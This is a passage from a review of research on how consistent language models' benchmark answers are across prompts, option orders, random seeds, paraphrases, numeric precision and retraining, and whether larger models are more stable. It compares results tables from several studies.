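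The questions came from MMLU-Pro, AGIEval (2,340 multiple-choice questions from exams such as the SAT and the American law school admission test) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). MATH has no options to reorder, so it was used only in the prompt and seed tests. The models saw no solved examples and could write up to 1,024 tokens before giving an answer in a fixed format.

The table gives the results of the prompt test for the three families. Accuracy is the average over the ten prompts, with the accuracy spread in brackets. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

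| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy (spread) | Consistency rate | AGIEval accuracy (spread) | Consistency rate | MATH accuracy (spread) | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.4 (15.3) | 47.9 | 53.9 (14.0) | 59.7 | 50.2 (5.2) | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.7 (13.5) | 72.0 | 72.0 (9.4) | 80.5 | 66.3 (8.0) | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 72.8 (4.4) | 79.8 | 77.0 (3.2) | 86.1 | 71.0 (4.6) | 69.8 |
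| Mistral Nemo 12B | 41.0 (13.1) | 46.7 | 52.4 (13.6) | 58.9 | 40.7 (3.2) | 36.9 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 63.6 (18.6) | 70.2 | 68.8 (13.7) | 74.3 | 70.9 (2.3) | 69.7 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 41.3 (10.2) | 49.1 | 52.4 (7.6) | 61.5 | 57.6 (2.1) | 58.3 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 62.1 (12.7) | 72.2 | 70.2 (10.5) | 80.5 | 67.6 (2.2) | 68.6 |

The MATH spread and consistency rate for Qwen-2 72B come from the paper's summary of all its tests. The published range for the prompt test alone, 52.1 to 65.2%, must be an error, because the average of 67.6% lies outside it.

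The consistency rate rises with model size in every family and on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 8B gave the same answer to two randomly chosen prompts less than half the time, while Llama-3.1 405B did so about four times in five.

On MATH, consistency rises about as much as accuracy. From the smallest to the largest Llama, accuracy increases by 21 points and consistency by 24. For the two Mistral models, the increases are 30 and 33 points. This is roughly what one would expect from accuracy alone, because two wrong answers to an open-ended problem seldom match, so most agreement comes from repeated right answers.

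### One prompt that widens the spread

On MMLU-Pro, however, the accuracy spread narrows with size only for Llama. It widens from 13.1 to 18.6 points for Mistral and from 10.2 to 12.7 for Qwen-2. Much of the spread comes from a single prompt, which includes the instruction to "reply with only a single letter". This prompt lowered the accuracy of all nine models on both multiple-choice benchmarks so sharply that Nalbandyan and colleagues treated it as an outlier. It is also the prompt under which Llama-3.1 70B correctly named William McKinley in the $500 bill example.

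The summary of all three tests leaves this prompt out, so its figures give a rough estimate of the spread without it. Mistral Large's lowest accuracy on MMLU-Pro rises from 49.9% to 59.2%, which halves its spread to about 9 points across the remaining nine prompts. Mistral Nemo's spread could be anything up to about 11 points, so it is unclear which of the two is steadier. For Qwen-2 the order reverses, and the 7B model has the larger spread, at about 7 points compared with at most 6 for the 72B. The order also reverses on AGIEval, where the spread is 7.6 points for the 7B model and 6.6 for the 72B.

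The outlier has much less influence on the consistency rate. Ten prompts form 45 pairs, and only nine include any given prompt. Suppose that, in each family, the smallest model never gave the same answer under the outlier as under any other prompt, and the larger models always did. Even then, the larger models would be more consistent on MMLU-Pro across the other nine prompts.

A prompt that forbids reasoning may lower a large model's accuracy more than a small model's, because the large model gains more from reasoning. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which tested how models answer multiple-choice questions when told to adopt a persona, found that accuracy varied more for Qwen2.5 14B than for Qwen2.5 7B, against the trend in the rest of the family. The paper attributes this to the prompts that ask for an explanation, which raised the larger model's accuracy more and so widened its spread. Four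 of the ten MMLU-Pro prompts in the NVIDIA study ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the same thing could have happened there. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the spread for Llama-3.1 405B was only 4.4 points with the outlier included.

### Order of the options and random seeds

The next table gives consistency rates for the other two tests.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reordered | AGIEval, reordered | MMLU-Pro, five seeds | AGIEval, five seeds | MATH, five seeds |
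|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.6% | 67.2% | 54.4% | 66.6% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 76.6% | 82.5% | 74.8% | 85.2% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 83.1% | 88.5% | 83.3% | 91.1% | 68.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 58.6% | 61.2% | 47.2% | 53.9% | 33.7% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 79.1% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 65.9% | 72.3% | 92.5% | 95.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 76.2% | 80.8% | 86.9% | 91.5% | 74.6% |

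In every family, the larger model answers more consistently when the options are reordered, and its accuracy varies less. The difference between sizes is largest in the Mistral pair. Mistral Nemo scored between 35.9% and 65.1% on AGIEval depending on which position held the right answers, while Mistral Large stayed between 66.8% and 68.8%. All the right answers in a run share one position, so this test exposes any preference for a particular letter, and Mistral Nemo's preference seems to be strong.

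For the Llama models, changing only the seed produced nearly as much disagreement as changing the prompt. The consistency rates for Llama-3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro were 74.8% across seeds and 72.0% across prompts, and on MATH they were almost identical. Almost none of this disagreement was visible in the accuracy scores. For Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by only about two points between seeds, but just 37.9% of the questions got the same answer all five times. For the 405B model, that share was 73.4%.

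Qwen-2 reverses the pattern. On MMLU-Pro, its 7B model had the highest consistency across seeds of all nine models, at 92.5%, but an accuracy of only 44.6%. Llama-3.1 405B had a consistency of 83.3% and an accuracy of 72.7%. Two runs cannot both be right more often than the model is right on average, so two runs of Qwen-2 7B must have given the same wrong answer in at least about 48% of cases. The minimum for Llama-3.1 405B is about 11%.

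On MMLU-Pro, Qwen-2 7B is the most consistent of the nine models across seeds but ranks seventh across prompts, at 49.1%. On MATH, where it has to write out a solution, its consistency across seeds falls to 68.3%, below that of Qwen-2 72B. This may be because the model names a letter immediately in the multiple-choice tests, so sampling affects little more than one token, whereas a model that reasons first samples hundreds of tokens that could change the result. Nalbandyan and colleagues did not test this explanation. Consistency across samples can also differ widely between families. In *BeliefScope* (2026), a Qwen model made the same choice in all three samples in 97.9% of cases, and a Llama model did so in 48.6%.

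Nalbandyan and colleagues also broke down the MATH results by difficulty. Across seeds, 85% of the easiest problems (level 1) got the same answer every time, compared with 29.6% of the hardest (level 5). They suggest that on a hard problem the model's probabilities are spread more evenly over possible next steps, so a new seed more often leads to a different solution. The figures seem to be for Llama-3.1 405B, the model in their detailed breakdown. They show that difficulty greatly affects stability within a single model, but testing whether size helps less on hard problems, as Hägele and colleagues argue, would require the same breakdown for the 8B and 70B models.

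### Why the NVIDIA researchers call size unreliable

Nalbandyan and colleagues conclude that size alone does not reliably predict consistency, but their own figures clearly favour the larger model within a family. Excluding the faulty MATH result, the two tables allow 31 comparisons between neighbouring sizes in the same family, and the larger model is more consistent in 29 of them. The two exceptions are the seed results for Qwen-2 on MMLU-Pro and AGIEval. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same seven models.

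The examples given for the conclusion compare models from different families or generations. Mistral Large has about 75% more parameters than Llama-3.1 70B, but their overall consistency on MMLU-Pro is almost the same, at 74.7% and 74.3%. Differences between families can hide a benefit of size within each family.

The other main example compares Llama-3 70B with the newer Llama-3.1 8B. According to the paper's summary, the 70B model is 1.7 points less consistent on MATH, with 50.4% against 52.1%. But if the 8B model's figure is an average of the separate tests, as the paper describes, it must be wrong, because the model scored 46.0% and 45.5% on those tests. The 70B model is three to four points more consistent in both. It is also more consistent on NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard*, a public ranking based on the same tests, with 49.0% against 42.9%.

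Size predicts consistency fairly well even across all nine models. In the summary of all tests, its rank correlation with consistency is 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, 0.78 on AGIEval and 0.71 on MATH. Accuracy predicts consistency better, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on each benchmark. This differs from what Karmakar and Chatterjee found among models of 1B to 8B, partly because the largest model here is almost 60 times the size of the smallest, and differences between families matter less over such a wide range.

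Two pairs of models help separate the effects of size and accuracy on consistency. Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3 70B had the same average accuracy on MATH across seeds, 50.8%, and the 70B model was only three points more consistent despite having almost nine times as many parameters. This suggests that size adds little consistency when accuracy is equal. In the other pair, tested on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 70B was about eight points more accurate than Llama-3 70B, but their overall consistency differed by less than a point, so the extra accuracy brought almost no extra consistency.

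Lunardi and colleagues reworded the questions rather than the instructions and also found high consistency in several large models, including Mistral Large, Qwen2.5 72B and a 70B model that NVIDIA built from Llama-3.1.

### Questions chosen for their instability

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, also compared models within the three families. Two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each reworded every question, giving three wordings including the original. Each wording appeared with eight orders of the options. For each question, Choi averaged a model's accuracy over the eight orders of each wording, then calculated the standard deviation of the three averages. The published score is a logarithm of the average standard deviation. The table converts it back to percentage points, so lower numbers mean more stability.

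| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | Variation between wordings | Mathematics: accuracy | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 78.1% | 22.0 | 73.8% | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 86.9% | 10.7 | 86.3% | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 88.2% | 10.4 | 93.4% | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 15.8 | 34.4% | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.5% | 11.5 | 89.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 13.9 | 94.2% | 4.5 |
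| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 86.6% | 11.4 | 93.5% | 6.1 |

The larger model varies less in every comparison except Qwen3 on mathematics. There the 4B model is more stable and also slightly more accurate, which fits the view that stability increases with competence. The larger Qwen3 model has 30B parameters, but only 3B are active, fewer than the 4B model uses.

The Llama comparison overstates the benefit of size. Choi kept only questions that Llama-3.1 8B answered correctly under all eight orders for one or two, but not all three, of the wordings. The 8B model was bound to look unstable on these questions, and almost any other model would have looked better on them. Between 70B and 405B, where this bias is much weaker, variation hardly changes on general knowledge but falls by more than a third on mathematics.

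Choi also trained the small models to reword a question and check that their answer stayed the same. On mathematics, this made Llama-3.1 8B more stable but less accurate. Its variation fell from 26.4 to 20.1 points, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

### Six sizes of Qwen3

Faghih and colleagues tested the most model sizes within one generation. They used greedy decoding for every model, so their results do not include seed variation. To vary the paraphrases, they asked GPT-4.1-mini either to restructure a question, for instance by reordering its clauses, or to adopt a tone such as formal or casual. After the checks on meaning described earlier, an average of 8.4 paraphrases remained for each GSM8K question.

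They then repeated the GSM8K comparison using only the paraphrases that a stronger model, GPT-5, also accepted. Agreement with human reviewers rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen3 0.6B and fell from 4.1% to 2.9% for Qwen3 32B. The larger model's advantage grew slightly under the stricter check, so flawed paraphrases do not explain it.

Each Qwen3 model can answer directly or write out long reasoning first. The table gives the mismatch rate without reasoning, then with it.

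| Qwen3 model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 9.1% → 28.4% |
| 1.7B | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 21.8% → 13.7% |
| 4B | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 20.3% → 18.8% |
| 8B | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 16.3% → 20.2% |
| 14B | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 16.3% → 19.2% |
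| 32B | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 15.0% → 20.5% |

Without reasoning, mismatches become much less common as model size increases on the two mathematics benchmarks, and about 40% less common on TruthfulQA. Most of the gain on mathematics comes between 0.6B and 4B. There is no sign of further improvement beyond 14B on any of the three benchmarks. The 32B model is slightly worse than the 14B on all of them, but on GSM8K the difference is only about eight of 970 questions.

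### Stability from declining to answer

The mismatch rate on SimpleQA does not follow this pattern. It rises from 9.1% for the 0.6B model to 21.8% for the 1.7B, and then falls only to about 15%. None of the Qwen3 models got more than 5% of the questions right, so changing the wording mostly affects whether the model attempts an answer, as in the earlier example of Qwen3 1.7B. The table shows the results for the original wording, without reasoning, sorted by how often each model declined to answer.

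| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 3.2% | 95.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.1% | 36.5% | 62.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.5% | 39.0% | 57.5% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.7% | 49.9% | 48.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2% | 67.8% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
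| Qwen3 14B | 5.0% | 70.2% | 24.8% | 16.3% |

Llama-3.1 8B looks far more stable than Llama-3 8B, its predecessor of the same size, because it declines nearly every question. Llama-3 8B attempts over 40% of them and has six times the mismatch rate. Llama-3.1 8B is not especially steady on the few questions it answers correctly. It got about ten right in the original wording, but three of those answers were no longer right in most paraphrases.

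The smallest Qwen3 model is an even clearer case. It attempted 9.7% of the questions in their original wording, but attempting was the majority response for only 1.6%, so it went back to declining most of the questions it had attempted. Its low mismatch rate is therefore almost no evidence of how stable its answers are when it gives them.

A user may still prefer a model that consistently declines to answer over one that gives a confident wrong answer, but how often a model declines also depends on the prompt. Faghih and colleagues asked models to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it, hoping to recover knowledge that a single wording missed. On a subset of SimpleQA, this reduced the share of questions that Qwen2.5 7B declined from 97% to 77%. Its right answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.1%, while its wrong answers rose from 2.4% to 21.8%. The researchers count this as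 an improvement because more answers were right, but most users would probably consider it worse.

### Strict and best-case accuracy

Strict accuracy counts only the questions a model gets right under every wording, and best-case accuracy counts those it gets right under at least one. The table shows both for Qwen3 without reasoning, with average accuracy between them.

| Qwen3 model | GSM8K: strict | Average | Best case | TruthfulQA: strict | Average | Best case |
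|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.2% | 58.3% | 87.1% | 8.5% | 21.3% | 43.1% |
| 1.7B | 47.1% | 77.4% | 94.0% | 7.0% | 18.3% | 37.4% |
| 4B | 59.6% | 85.6% | 96.1% | 16.9% | 38.6% | 63.0% |
| 8B | 62.3% | 87.0% | 96.6% | 31.9% | 49.9% | 68.3% |
| 14B | 68.1% | 89.0% | 96.9% | 41.2% | 60.8% | 74.3% |
| 32B | 67.9% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.5% |

The paper contains two conflicting sets of strict accuracies for GSM8K, and the table uses the lower one. The higher set gives 86.0% for the 32B model, which would leave only 10.7% of questions with both right and wrong answers. Two random wordings can disagree on at most half of those questions, or about 5% of all questions, but the measured disagreement was 9%.

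From 1.7B to 32B, best-case accuracy on GSM8K rises by less than three points, while strict accuracy rises by almost 21. The larger models solve few problems that the 1.7B model never solves, but they answer correctly under many more wordings. On TruthfulQA both measures rise by nearly 40 points, so the larger models answer more questions correctly and do so more reliably.

Even at 32B, strict accuracy on GSM8K is 21 points below average accuracy. At every size, the ordinary benchmark score overstates how many questions a model answers correctly regardless of phrasing, though it does so least for the two largest models.

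### What reasoning adds

Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate for all six Qwen3 sizes on GSM8K, MATH-500 and TruthfulQA. On MATH-500, the 1.7B model with reasoning had a mismatch rate of 1.6% (only two mismatches in 127 questions), compared with 6.2% for the 32B model without it. The smaller model was also more accurate across wordings, at 95.9% against 87.7%, so in this comparison greater stability went with higher accuracy rather than larger size.

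GSM8K has far more questions, and with reasoning, models of different sizes can be compared at almost the same accuracy. The next table gives the chance that two random wordings produce one right and one wrong answer, followed by the chance that they produce different numbers. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which has 21B total and 3.6B active parameters.

| Model | Average accuracy | Disagreement on correctness | Disagreement on the number |
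|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, with reasoning | 78.4% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, without | 77.4% | 16% | 23% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with reasoning | 85.4% | 12% | 15% |
| Qwen3 4B, without | 85.6% | 12% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.1% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B, without | 89.0% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B, without | 88.9% | 9% | 11% |

Models with equal accuracy are almost equally stable, whatever their size. This supports the competence view more strongly than a correlation alone would, because the built-in link between accuracy and agreement sets only wide limits at these levels, and the models could have differed considerably in stability. But the result comes from one benchmark of fairly easy problems, and most of the models belong to one family. The MMLU-Pro results for the two generations of Llama 70B show that equal stability and equal accuracy do not always occur together.

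Although the average over the four benchmarks is favourable, reasoning raised the mismatch rate on SimpleQA for four of the six sizes. Much of this increase is probably due to changes in how often the models declined to answer. With reasoning, Qwen3 0.6B declined 38% of the original questions instead of 90%, and its mismatch rate tripled. Qwen3 32B went from mostly giving wrong answers to giving wrong answers and declining about equally often, so a paraphrase could more easily switch it from one to the other.

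Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may come from which questions were kept. Faghih and colleagues used four language models as graders and kept a grade only when at least three agreed, including both closed models. For Qwen3 8B, this left 382 questions with reasoning off and 262 with it on. If the discarded questions were the ambiguous ones, discarding them would by itself make the model look more stable. On GSM8K, almost the same number of questions remained in both modes for the 8B model, so the smaller improvement there is more trustworthy.

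Other studies found less benefit from reasoning. When Lunardi and colleagues had models reason step by step five times and take the majority answer, consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tested models on questions about cities and found that reasoning did not make Qwen3 or Gemma 4 more consistent between seeds. Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning was the second least stable set-up tested.

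## Repeated runs and random seeds

Results can vary "between seeds" or "between runs" because of random sampling, rounding in the hardware, or retraining. A model can be stable against one of these and not another, and the evidence about model size differs for each.

### How the variation arises

When a model samples its tokens, each draw affects all the later ones. At a low temperature, each draw is nearly deterministic unless the most likely tokens have similar probabilities. With two possible tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raises a 60% chance to 79% and a 90% chance to 99.9%.

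Greedy decoding removes the random draws but not the rounding differences. Servers usually process several prompts together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the rounding. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when more people are using the server. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software from Thinking Machines Lab that prevents this by making the calculation independent of the batch. The software slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and different types of chip can still give different results.

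At temperature zero, rounding can still change some answers, but far fewer than sampling can. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that this remaining variation affects only items where the model gives two options almost equal probability, while sampling can change any answer with a probability below one.

A training seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. Models trained from different seeds may give different answers to the same prompt, even with greedy decoding and exact arithmetic. This matters when a model is replaced with a retrained version, but not when the same model is run twice.

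### The noise in a total score

Let pᵢ again be the chance that one run answers question i correctly. The question adds 1 to the number of right answers with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the draws for different questions are independent, these variances add up. Taking the square root and dividing by the number of questions, N, gives

standard deviation of the score = √[Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / N.

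The table shows the result when the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.1. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.3 points |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.2 points |
| AIME | 30 | 5.8 points |

Every row has the same underlying instability. An average of 0.1 means that two runs disagree on correctness for 20% of the questions, twice that average. On MMLU-Pro, about 2,400 answers would change between right and wrong, roughly 1,200 in each direction, so the gains and losses nearly cancel and the two scores typically differ by about 0.4 points. This is how accuracy could stay within about two points in the five-seed test by Nalbandyan and colleagues while most answers changed at least once. On AIME, only about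 six answers would change, but each is worth 3.3 points.

A small standard deviation may therefore mean only that a benchmark is long. But when models are tested on the same questions, comparing their standard deviations indicates which one changes its answers more. In *EasyMath*, Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025) ran three small models ten times each on everyday mathematics problems.

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of the score |
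|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 24.1% | 1.71 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.1% | 1.11 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.8% | 0.30 points |

Accuracy explains only part of the decline. If the errors of Gemma, the larger model, were as scattered across questions as SmolLM2's, its standard deviation would be about 1.2 points, four times the measured figure. Size may not explain the rest, because the three models come from three different developers.

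### Ten repetitions of each question

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, counted changes in individual answers. They asked each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and called a question consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. This test is fairly strict, since a question will pass only about 74% of the time if the model has a 90% chance of choosing one particular option on each run, and about 38% of the time if that chance is 80%.

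The table gives the share of consistent questions on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions. Accuracy is the average at temperature 0.3.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistent at 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B base | 46.5% | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B base | 57.5% | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Granite 3.1 8B instruct | 64.0% | 78% | 57% | 44% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 48.5% | 74% | 49% | 34% |
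| Llama 3 8B base | 59.0% | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 64.5% | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B instruct (47B total, 13B active) | 70.0% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B instruct | 82.6% | 96% | 91% | 87% |

At the lowest temperature, most of the small models answered between 50 and 80% of the questions consistently, and the three larger models answered at least 96% consistently. The gap widened as the temperature rose. At temperature 1, the instruct version of Llama 3 8B fell to 50%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell only to 94%. The 8B model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points at that temperature, so its inconsistency on half of the questions was almost undetectable from its total score.

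Accuracy does not explain the whole difference in consistency between the small and larger models. Mixtral was only about five points more accurate than Llama 3 8B instruct at temperature 0.3, but 20 points more consistent. It repeated wrong answers on 29% of the questions. Small models can behave like this too, as Qwen-2 7B did in the five-seed test.

Several features of the experiment weaken it as a test of size. Only the two Granite base models share a generation and type of training, and their sizes, 2B and 8B, cover a narrow range. Granite 3.1 2B instruct would have given a second such pair, but its published results on MMLU-Redux are identical to those of Granite 3.2 8B instruct in every column, which is probably a copying error. Llama 3.3 70B also ran on a different system from the others. Pinhanez and colleagues add that larger models may have seen more of the benchmark during training,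 and a memorized answer would be unusually stable.

The spread of Mixtral's accuracy also changes oddly with temperature. The standard deviation is 9.3 points at temperature 0.3, only 0.1 at 0.7, and 10.5 at 1. These figures may be printing errors, or one of the ten runs may have failed. A single failed run need not lower the consistency score, because a question still counts as consistent when one answer differs.

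The researchers repeated the test on MedQA, a set of five-option questions from the American medical licensing examination, but only with small models. At temperature 0.3, the share of questions answered consistently ranged from 20% for the original Llama 7B to 88% for a medical version of Llama 3 8B. This range excludes another medical model because its published shares add up to 109%.

The larger Granite model's advantage in consistency disappeared on MedQA. Granite 3.1 8B base was consistent on 40% of the questions and the 2B base on 49%, although the 8B was more accurate, at 35% against 27%. The 2B base was consistently wrong on 39% of the questions and consistently right on 9%. The instruct versions of both models were consistent on 75%.

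Repeating a question can help a user identify reliable answers, but only when the model performs well on the subject. On MMLU-Redux at temperature 1, Llama 3 8B instruct was right on 86% of the questions it answered consistently, compared with 62% overall. On MedQA at temperature 0.3, Mistral 7B Instruct was right on only 29% of the questions it answered consistently.

### Sixteen seeds for reasoning models

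In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, including the 7B model discussed earlier. They ran two experiments at a temperature of 0.6. In one, they ran each benchmark 64 times with new random seeds. In the other, they ran each question 16 times with each of 16 seeds and averaged the scores for each seed.

The table gives the average accuracy over the 64 runs and the standard deviation of a single run, calculated from the published scores. The range is the difference between the best and worst of the 16 seeds.

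| Model | AIME 2024: average | Standard deviation | Range, 16 seeds | GPQA Diamond: average | Standard deviation | Range, 16 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 5.9 | 18.4 | 40.3% | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| 7B | 54.4% | 6.6 | 23.3 | 54.7% | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| 14B | 69.2% | 5.2 | 18.1 | 61.3% | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 32B | 71.8% | 5.3 | 8.3 | 67.4% | 2.3 | 3.9 |

The AIME figures are close to the 5.8 points in the earlier example. Noise this large can change which model looks better. On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored 65.0% with its best seed, while the 14B model scored 58.1% with its worst.

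On GPQA Diamond, the range across 16 seeds narrows with each increase in size. On AIME 2024 it narrows clearly only at 32B, and on AIME 2025 it shows no steady trend (13.3, 10.0, 19.7 and 10.8 points).

Averaging causes part of the narrowing. If a seed fully determined the output, all 16 repetitions would be identical, and their average would be as noisy as a single run. For each model, Zhu and colleagues recorded how many repetitions it took for the average to stop changing in 48 combinations of seed and benchmark. Two repetitions were always enough for the 1.5B and 7B models. The 14B model needed all 16 in 44 combinations, and the 32B model needed at least four repetitions in 46 combinations. The larger models' repetitions must therefore have differed despite the fixed seed, probably because of rounding, so averaging them cancelled some of the noise.

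The 64 separate runs avoid this problem, and they show no gain in stability from 14B to 32B. On GPQA Diamond, the standard deviation falls by about 30% between 7B and 14B and then stays level. Rearranging the formula gives a disagreement rate equal to twice the number of questions times the variance of the score. By this estimate, two runs disagree on correctness for about 38% of the GPQA Diamond questions at 1.5B, 41% at 7B, and 20% at both 14B and 32B. On AIME 2024, the rates are about 21% at 1.5B, 26% at 7B, and 17% at both 14B and 32B.

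Disagreement on GPQA Diamond halved, which is much more than the rise in accuracy would produce. If corrected agreement had stayed the same, the rise from 55% to 61% accuracy would have reduced disagreement only from 41% to about 39%. But DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B models from versions of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, and the other two from general versions. The improvement on science questions occurs where the starting model changes, so it may have little to do with size. The right answer was also always option A in these runs, so any model with a preference for A would look both more accurate and more stable.

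Anyone comparing such models needs many runs. To estimate a score to within e points with 90% confidence, the number of runs must be at least

(1.645 × standard deviation / e)².

Zhu and colleagues calculate that the four models need 73 to 116 runs on AIME 2024 for a margin of one point, but only 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond. These runs reduce the uncertainty about the average score but don't make any single answer more stable.

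### Rounding and model size

Under greedy decoding, rounding changes the chosen token only if it shifts the tokens' scores by more than the gap between the top two. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often this happens in Qwen2.5 0.5B. They had the model predict the next token at 32,640 points in existing texts, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. In float16, a 16-bit format, the top token changed 62 times (0.19%). Every change occurred where the gap was below 0.05, although only 4.3% of the predictions were that close.

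The number format strongly affects how many predictions change. In a comparison on a single type of chip, 45 predictions changed in float16, 320 (about 1%) in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, and none in a 32-bit format. Rounding is much more likely to change a long answer than a short one. At the bfloat16 rate, if changes were independent and equally likely at every token, a greedy answer of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

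A difference in one token can change all the text after it. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in bfloat16 and float16 on identical hardware. Across six models with 1.1B to 7B parameters, the two formats produced different text for 49 to 100% of prompts. Changing the format switched 19% of Qwen2.5 3B's GSM8K answers between right and wrong.

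However, different text can still produce the same result. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, only 26.2% of the same model's programs were identical in both formats, but 97.6% had the same test outcome. Studies that compare complete texts will therefore report much more instability than those that compare final answers.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, tested the effect of size using Gemma 3 models of 270M, 1B, 4B and 12B parameters. They ran prompts 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts and measured how much the token probabilities varied. The variation was similar across the four models. In each model, it was largest for mid-range probabilities and very small for those near 0 and 1.

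The conversion from scores to probabilities explains this pattern. With two possible tokens, a small change d in the difference between their scores changes the probability p of the first by about

p(1 − p) × d.

If d is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 points and a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points. Rounding thus disturbs small and large models by about the same amount, but a model that is confident at most steps is less likely to change its answer. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' results probably vary more than others' because their token probabilities and answer lengths differ. Greater confidence could make a larger model more stable, but longer answers could make it less so. They did not measure how often final answers changed at each size, so the net effect of size is unknown.

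In *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), models estimated the strength of causal relationships at temperature zero, with 25 runs per task. Llama 3.3 70B's estimates varied noticeably between runs, while Llama 3.1 8B usually gave identical results. But the models ran on outside services, and the paper suggests that hardware or software there may have caused the variation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

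### Training the same model again

Training a large model many times is too expensive for most researchers, so evidence about training seeds comes from very small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten versions of the open Pythia models at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters). Versions of the same size differed only in their initial parameters and the order and grouping of their training text.

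Average accuracy was similar across training seeds at each size, except in two runs at the largest size, 410M, both of which had sudden jumps in training error. Two runs out of 50 are too few to show that larger models are less reliable to train, but they don't suggest that larger models are more reliable either.

Individual answers varied much more than accuracy. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the options the models chose. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly over the options, that means two versions choose the same option about 63% of the time. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, early in training, when the models had barely begun to learn the tasks. The researchers suspect that all versions were choosing the same wrong answers at that stage.

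Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten versions at each size. They compared the probabilities the models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two models with probabilities P and Q, this is

Σ P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)],

which is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as their predictions differ. Training had four phases:

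- Until about step 16, all versions gave nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, so they were similar.
- Until about step 256, they became more similar as they learned how common each token is.
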